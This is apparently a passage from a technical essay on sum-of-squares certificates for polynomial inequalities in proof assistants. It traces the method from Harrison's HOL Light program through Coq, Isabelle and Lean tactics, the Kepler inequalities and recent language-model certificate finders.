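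Nobody knows in advance how high the degree must go, and each increase adds monomials and makes the matrices larger. If the statement is false, no certificate exists, and the program keeps raising the degree limit until the user stops it. The program also raises the limit when a certificate exists but rounding has failed, because it does not distinguish this from having no certificate.

### Why rounding fails

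Rounding is safe when the solver's matrix lies well inside the set of positive semidefinite matrices, because a small change then keeps it in the set. Rounding can fail when the polynomial's minimum is exactly zero. For example, the Gram matrix of (x + y)² for the monomials x and y has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). If the two off-diagonal entries become 1.0001, the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite, because x = 1 and y = −1 give −0.0002.

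This mistake would not occur in Harrison's program, because the coefficients of (x + y)² determine every entry of the matrix, leaving nothing to round. But the same difficulty arises when some entries are free. Suppose p is zero at some point, and let z be the list of monomial values there, so that zᵀQz = 0. If Q is positive semidefinite, then Qz must also be 0, which is a stronger condition. Rounding preserves zᵀQz = 0, since the rounded matrix still represents p exactly, but it usually makes Qz nonzero.

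The source code contains a striking case, a polynomial with nine terms and degree 12 that Harrison took from a paper by Zeng and others. The direct search for squares failed on it, and Harrison noted with surprise that it failed "only on rounding". He wondered whether a poor choice of monomials was to blame. The polynomial is in fact a single square:

((x²y + z)(y − xz²))²

The polynomial is zero wherever either factor is zero, and only one Gram matrix for it is positive semidefinite. The general procedure eventually proved the inequality at degree limit 12.

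The program does solve some problems of this sort. For example, it proved that 2(xz + xy + yz) − (x² + y² + z²) is at least 12 when x, y and z lie between 2 and 4, and the expression equals 12 when all three are 2. Trying small denominators first helps because rounding then often recovers the exact values if they are simple fractions.

In 2007 Harrison wished for a more precise SDP solver, but by 2010 he was no longer sure how far one would solve the problem. His doubt seems justified. Extra digits help when the permitted range is narrow, but when only one matrix works, the program has to find its entries exactly.

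### Polynomials in one variable

Harrison's work at Intel produced many problems that SDP handles badly. Floating-point software approximates functions such as sine and exponential with polynomials, and a verification has to bound the error. Harrison describes the typical task as proving that a short polynomial p stays within ε of a longer polynomial f for all x with |x| ≤ k. The coefficients have 60 to 200 bits. The program passes numbers to CSDP with 20 significant decimal digits, or about 66 bits, so the longer coefficients lose most of their digits before the search begins. The difference f − p also comes very close to the bound ε, which leaves little room for rounding error.

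These problems have only one variable, and for them the 2007 paper introduced a method that does not use SDP. If a polynomial is never negative, its complex roots come in conjugate pairs a + ib and a − ib, and any real root occurs an even number of times. Multiply together the factors for one root from each pair. The product has the form q + ir, where q and r are real polynomials, and the remaining factors give q − ir. Apart from the leading coefficient, the polynomial is therefore

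(q + ir)(q − ir) = q² + r²

For example, x⁴ + 3x² + 2 has the roots ±i and ±i√2. Multiplying x − i by x − i√2 gives a polynomial with real part q = x² − √2 and imaginary part r = −(1 + √2)x. The sum q² + r² equals the original polynomial, but q and r have irrational coefficients. If 1.42 replaces √2, the sum exceeds the original polynomial by 0.0164(x² + 1), and the proof fails.

The remedy is to set aside a small margin beforehand. Chevillard, Harrison and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient and accurate computation of upper bounds of approximation errors*, corrected the 2007 description of the method and extended it. Their version has four steps:

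1. Divide out repeated factors exactly, using greatest common divisors. This removes any real roots, so the polynomial that remains is strictly positive.
2. Find a small ε such that the polynomial stays positive after subtracting ε(1 + x² + x⁴ + … + x²ᵐ), where 2m is its degree. The program halves ε until Sturm's method finds no real roots.
3. Compute the complex roots of this reduced polynomial to high precision and form the two squares from rational approximations. They miss the reduced polynomial by a small remainder.
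4. Add the remainder to the margin from step 2 and write the total as a sum of squares.

In the last step, even powers cause no difficulty, because the margin contains a positive multiple of each one. An odd power such as cx³, with c positive, can be rewritten as

cx³ = c(x² + x/2)² − c(x⁴ + x²/4)

The first term is a square, and the margin covers the second if c is small enough. If c is too large, the program computes the roots more precisely.

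The first step deals exactly with the zeros that spoil rounding in the SDP method. The root-finder, from the algebra system PARI/GP, can work to any precision, so the method can also handle long coefficients. In *Positive Univariate Polynomials*, Bender, di Dio and Tsigaridas (2025) analysed a slightly modified version. It needs at most d + 3 squares for a polynomial of degree d, and its running time grows roughly as d³ + d²τ, where τ is the number of bits in the largest coefficient. This running-time bound improved on the best earlier one by a factor of d.

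Substituting x = y²/(1 + y²) turns a polynomial bound on the interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 into a bound for all real y. As y varies, x takes every value from 0 up to but not including 1, and the bound extends to x = 1 by continuity. Multiplying by a power of 1 + y² clears the denominators, so x(1 − x), for instance, becomes y². Chevillard and colleagues also showed how to translate the resulting squares back into a certificate in x, built from squares and the factors x and 1 − x.

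They tested the method on ten approximation problems. For a degree-5 approximation to eˣ − 1, the search for squares took 1.6 seconds. For a degree-25 approximation to eˣ, with an error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵⁸, it took 155 seconds. Their ordinary program, which established the same bounds without a formal proof, took less than a second on every problem. They considered the extra time acceptable because they had not optimised their code and a developer usually needs the certificate only once.

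Sums of squares handled only one of the proof's two steps, however. Because eˣ is not a polynomial, the proof uses an intermediate polynomial T, a longer and more accurate approximation than p. A certificate can bound the distance between p and T, since both are polynomials. For the distance between T and eˣ, Chevillard and colleagues saw "no shortcut" to formalising the theory of such approximations inside the prover, and that work was still unfinished in 2010.

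## How later systems changed the search, the rounding and the checking

### Reusing the search code

A wrong certificate fails the check, so other provers could adopt Harrison's search program without proving anything about it. According to the header of Coq's copy of the program, Laurent Théry separated the parts that do not depend on HOL. Frédéric Besson then used them to supply certificates to micromega, Coq's package of arithmetic procedures.

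Coq still runs the search as a separate program. The code in Debian's *csdpcert.ml* reads a problem, calls Harrison's procedure and writes out a certificate if it finds one. If any error occurs during the general search, the program reports that there is no certificate, which is acceptable only because this code doesn't have to be trusted.

Chaieb and Meyer brought the method to Isabelle in *HOL/Library/Sum_of_Squares/sum_of_squares.ML*. They kept Harrison's sequence of denominators and his rising degree limit, but their version accepts either a solver or a finished certificate. A user can paste the certificate into the proof, which Isabelle can then repeat "without calling an external prover", according to its documentation.

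One example in Chaieb and Meyer's *Theory SOS_Cert* states that 3x + 7a < 4 and 3 < 2x imply a < 0. The stored certificate contains the multipliers 2, 3 and 14, the last of them for the negated conclusion a ≥ 0:

2(4 − 3x − 7a) + 3(2x − 3) + 14a = −1

Storing certificates also protects a proof from changes in the solver, such as whatever made Harrison's integer-division example stop working well.

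### Rounding when there is no room

Harrison's rounding needs the solver's matrix to stay positive semidefinite when its entries change slightly. In *On the Generation of Positivstellensatz Witnesses in Degenerate Cases*, Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) handle problems where no solution has this margin. They use the solver's approximate solution to guess exact equations that every solution must satisfy.

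With the monomials x², y² and xy, the Gram matrices of (x² − y²)² have rows (1, λ, 0), (λ, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −2 − 2λ), and only λ = −1 gives a positive semidefinite one. A solver might return λ = −0.99999998. Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, 1, 0) gives (1 + λ, 1 + λ, 0), which is almost zero for that λ. If the program guesses that this product is exactly zero, it gets the equation 1 + λ = 0 and recovers λ = −1.

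Harrison's program would also solve this example, because the nearest whole number is right. The new method helps when many entries have to be right at once. If a solution that is not on the edge of the solution set sends a vector to zero, every other solution does too, so adding this condition as an equation excludes no solutions. The program looks for such a vector with small whole-number entries using the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice. It then adds the equation, solves the smaller problem that results, and repeats until there is room to round. A bad guess at the vector can make the program miss a certificate, but a final exact check prevents it from returning a false one.

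Harrison gave Monniaux and Corbineau 14 problems that his own program had failed to solve, and they found certificates for all of them, some of which took up megabytes. For a system of inequalities that they had built around a short certificate, their program found a different one, too long to print, in 4.4 seconds. They also turned certificates for other polynomials into Coq proofs. Coq checked most of these in a few seconds, but one took more than seven minutes and another was too large for Coq to read.

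Exact fractions cause much of this growth. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, avoid it by keeping the solver's floating-point matrix Q. This matrix represents p only approximately, so

p = zᵀ(Q + E)z

for some error matrix E. Nobody needs to know E exactly. Comparing coefficients gives a bound δ on the size of its entries. If Q has s rows and stays positive semidefinite after one subtracts sδ from each diagonal entry, then Q + E is positive semidefinite for every E within that bound.

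To test the reduced matrix, they use Cholesky decomposition, which tries to write a matrix M as RᵀR. Such an R proves that M is positive semidefinite, because zᵀMz is then the squared length of Rz. The algorithm fails if it has to take the square root of a negative number. In floating-point arithmetic it may wrongly succeed, but a theorem of Siegfried Rump bounds the possible error and shows that M is positive semidefinite if the decomposition succeeds after one subtracts a further small number c from the diagonal. For typical matrices with up to 1,000 rows, c is at most 10⁻¹⁰, while sδ may be around 10⁻⁵, so subtracting c as well makes almost no difference.

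The method can usually prove p < q only if p + ε < q for some positive ε, so it is of little use for an inequality that becomes an equality somewhere. In their later talk *ValidSDP* (2023), Martin-Dorel and Roux say that it "almost never works" when the solution set has no interior. Monniaux and Corbineau's method addresses those problems.

The 2017 tactic proved 27 of 42 test problems within 15 minutes each. At least three of the 42 were false. Monniaux and Corbineau's program found certificates for 20. Of the three other tools whose proofs a proof assistant had checked, two proved 14 problems each and one proved 17. Some of these tools require a fixed range for every variable, so they could not attempt every problem. The comparison did not include Harrison's own tactic.

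The tools differed most on high-degree polynomials. The tactic took 502 seconds to prove one with four variables and degree 12, and no other tool produced a proof. But Monniaux and Corbineau's program solved two problems that the tactic could not. By 2023 the tactic solved 29 of the 42 problems, but it no longer solved the degree-12 problem because the untrusted search now failed.

### Checking by verified computation

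Harrison's tactic expands polynomials by inference, whereas Coq can run a function while it checks a proof. Martin-Dorel and Roux wrote a function that takes a polynomial, a list of monomials and a matrix, and returns true or false. They proved once that if the function returns true, the polynomial is never negative, so Coq only has to run the function for each new inequality.

This is reflection applied only to the checker. The 7,400 lines of OCaml and C code that translate the problem, call the solver and test its answer remain unverified. The Coq development also shows the gap Harrison warned about between functions in a logic and efficient code. About 3,000 of its 13,600 lines connect convenient mathematical definitions to versions that Coq can run. Another 5,100 cover the Cholesky algorithm, whose paper proof takes six pages.

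The tactic often took 10 to 50 times as long as the same procedure outside Coq, mainly because Coq had to emulate floating-point arithmetic. A later version can use the processor's own floating-point operations, but this requires adding them to Coq's kernel, much as ProofPower had made addition of numerals primitive. Harrison's argument from search therefore holds for finding the matrix, but checking a large matrix is also a long computation, and reflection has the advantage there.

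*A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026) settles a case of a conjecture about matrices with nonnegative entries, using a sum-of-squares certificate that was produced outside Lean and checked in Lean. The checking program expands the certificate and compares it with the target polynomial, and a theorem guarantees that the program's simplifications never change a polynomial's value.

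### The Kepler inequalities

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which oranges are usually stacked. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 using large computations, and in 2003 Hales announced a project, Flyspeck, to verify the proof formally. The proof includes 985 nonlinear inequalities, many of which have six variables and contain square roots and arctangents.

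In *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, Solovyev and Hales (2013) did not use sums of squares, which they describe as a method for polynomial inequalities. They rejected quantifier elimination because it scales badly with the number of variables. A technique based on Bernstein polynomials did poorly on special functions in many variables.

Their method divides the region into boxes and bounds the function on each one. Simply combining the ranges of subexpressions gives poor bounds. To prove that x − arctan x < 1 for x between 0 and 1, one might subtract the range of arctan x, from 0 to π/4, from the range of x. The result runs from −π/4 to 1, which is not quite enough. A Taylor interval instead uses the value and slope at the midpoint and a bound on the second derivative:

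0.04 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5³ < 0.4

An untrusted program searches for a suitable division into boxes and records it as a certificate. HOL Light can then skip the search but still has to do most of the arithmetic, because it must recompute the bounds on the boxes by inference, and difficult inequalities need many boxes.

In 2013, formally checking the inequalities in the proof of the Kepler conjecture was about 3,000 times slower than running the ordinary C++ program, which took about nine hours for the whole set. Solovyev and Hales, who had verified 130 inequalities by then, estimated that one computer would need more than four years, although 3,000 times nine hours is closer to three years. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the finished project needed about 5,000 processor hours for this part. That is roughly 500 times as long as the C++ program took, but the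 work could be spread over many machines. The main argument, which reduces the conjecture to these inequalities and two other large computations, took about five hours to check.

### Harrison's design in Lean

Lean lacked a sum-of-squares tactic for years. In *Decision procedure for `(ℝ,+,*,≤)`*, Irving (2023) asked other users for a decision procedure for real inequalities. One suggested `nlinarith`, Lean's existing tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, but another replied that `nlinarith` got stuck on 2xy ≤ x² + y². Heather Macbeth said she had long thought it would be nice to port Harrison's method.

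Lean's *sos*, a tactic from 2026, finds a certificate in the same way as Harrison's program, with the same solver and sequence of denominators. Lean's kernel then evaluates a verified checker on the certificate. A variant, `sos?`, prints the certificate for the user to store, as in Isabelle.

To prove a strict inequality p > 0, the tactic looks for a positive number ε such that p − ε is a sum of squares. For example, ε = ½ works for x² + y² + 1.

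Harrison's program keeps raising its degree limit. By default, Lean's version instead derives a single limit from the degrees of the goal and hypotheses, and stops if the search fails at that limit. This avoids endless searches but misses any proof that needs a higher degree.

It also uses a narrower form of certificate. If the hypotheses are g₁ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ 0 and so on, it writes the target as

σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

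where each σ is a sum of squares. The hypotheses are never multiplied together. No certificate of this form, whatever its degree, shows that x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 imply xy ≥ 0. At the origin σ₀ would have to be zero, and comparing the linear terms shows that σ₁ and σ₂ would be zero there too. The terms of degree two in σ₀ would then have to equal xy, which can be negative.

Motzkin's polynomial M fails by default, since it is not a sum of squares. An optional setting adds the negated goal, −M > 0, as a hypothesis and searches for

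M = σ₀ + σ₁(−M)

This is the same as (1 + σ₁)M = σ₀. Harrison's certificate with the multiplier 1 + x² + y² has this form, with σ₁ = x² + y². Rounding the solver's matrix can make it no longer positive semidefinite, so the tactic uses facial reduction. It estimates which vectors the matrix sends to zero, replaces them with exact rational vectors, and adds equations requiring the matrix to send those vectors to zero. Monniaux and Corbineau's method uses the same idea, but the tactic does not need the LLL algorithm.

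The option is off by default because each attempt may require several larger searches. The tactic also cannot use certificates with irrational coefficients, so it fails if the only suitable squares involve √2. The documentation gives many working examples but no timings or comparisons with other tools.

### Language models as certificate finders

Since the kernel checks only the certificate, a language model can replace the solver. In *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate an approximate sum of squares for a given polynomial.

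Training examples are easy to make by first choosing a positive semidefinite matrix and then multiplying it out to get a polynomial with a known sum-of-squares decomposition. The model was trained on more than a million such pairs. Further training rewarded it for proposals whose expansion came close to the given polynomial.

Gauss–Newton iteration then numerically adjusts the coefficients of the proposed squares to reduce the error. If small changes to the resulting matrix would leave it positive semidefinite, the program rounds it and restores the exact coefficients. If not, it looks for rational vectors that preserve the matrix's rank. Finally, Lean expands both sides of the exact identity and proves that the squares are nonnegative.

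A wrong proposal can therefore still lead to a proof if it is close enough for these steps to repair. If the steps fail, the inequality remains unproved.

Zuo and colleagues tested the system, NSPI, on 522 inequalities in 3 to 10 variables. Of these, 102 came from competitions and similar sources, and the other 420 were synthetic. NSPI proved 43% of the first group and 26% of the second. The table gives the percentage each system solved within an hour.

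| System | 3 variables | 5 variables | 8 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maple (algebra system) | 97.6 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Z3 (automatic solver) | 97.6 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| LIPS (language model with algebra) | 71.4 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (trained to write Lean proofs) | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general language model) | 22.6 | 36.7 | 15.0 |
| NSPI | 44.1 | 36.7 | 21.7 |

NSPI solved 11.7% of the ten-variable problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.7%. The older symbolic tools were far better on three-variable problems, so the model's advantage appears only on larger problems.

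The comparison omits the most relevant baseline, an ordinary SDP solver with careful rounding. For a polynomial of degree four in ten variables, the Gram matrix has at most 66 rows, which is small for such a solver. The results show that a language model can find certificates, but not whether it finds any that Harrison's approach would miss.

In *IneqAgent* (2026), a language-model agent plans the proof and calls a sum-of-squares program when it needs one. If the program finds an exact certificate, the system uses it to produce a Lean proof. Otherwise, the agent receives feedback and can try another approach.

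### A certificate with 1.5 million coefficients

The Vasc inequality concerns positive numbers arranged in a circle. For eleven of them, it states that the sum of the eleven fractions

(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂)

is never negative. Two groups proved it independently in 2026. Xu and Yu (2026), in *A Finite Certificate for the Positive n = 11 Vasc Inequality*, did not use sums of squares. They split the problem by the order of the numbers into 10!, or 3,628,800, polynomials. For about 3.36 million of these, the coefficients alone settled the matter, and the rest needed further certificates.

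*Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves the inequality using only two polynomial identities. Clearing denominators turns the claim into P ≥ 0 for a polynomial P of degree 11. Subtracting the smallest of the eleven positive numbers from all of them gives a point where one number is zero. The first identity shows that P is nonnegative at this point. The second shows that P never decreases as one adds the same amount back to every number.

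An SDP solver supplied approximate matrices, which a program then rounded and repaired. The two identities contain 605 Gram matrices and about 1.5 million coefficients. The largest of these matrices has 184 rows. One of the multipliers has a further matrix. The certificate files take up 54 megabytes.

To avoid decomposing these matrices during the check, Guo and colleagues supply a second matrix R for each matrix A. The checker computes RARᵀ and confirms that each diagonal entry is larger than the absolute values of the other entries in its row added together. Any symmetric matrix with this property is positive definite. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3) gives

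3a² − 4ab + 3b² = a² + b² + 2(a − b)²

All of this needs only whole-number arithmetic. Two Python programs check both identities in less than nine seconds in total.

AI agents wrote the informal proof, the certificates, the Lean code and the manuscript. The published files do not include everything needed to repeat the search, but the proof does not depend on the search.

The Lean proof depends on more than the kernel. For the large computations, it uses `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. The final theorem relies on 1,215 such axioms, so a compiler error could in principle make it false. The Python check gives independent evidence for the arithmetic, though not for the Lean theorem as a whole. Guo and colleagues suggest verifying the large computations another way in future work.
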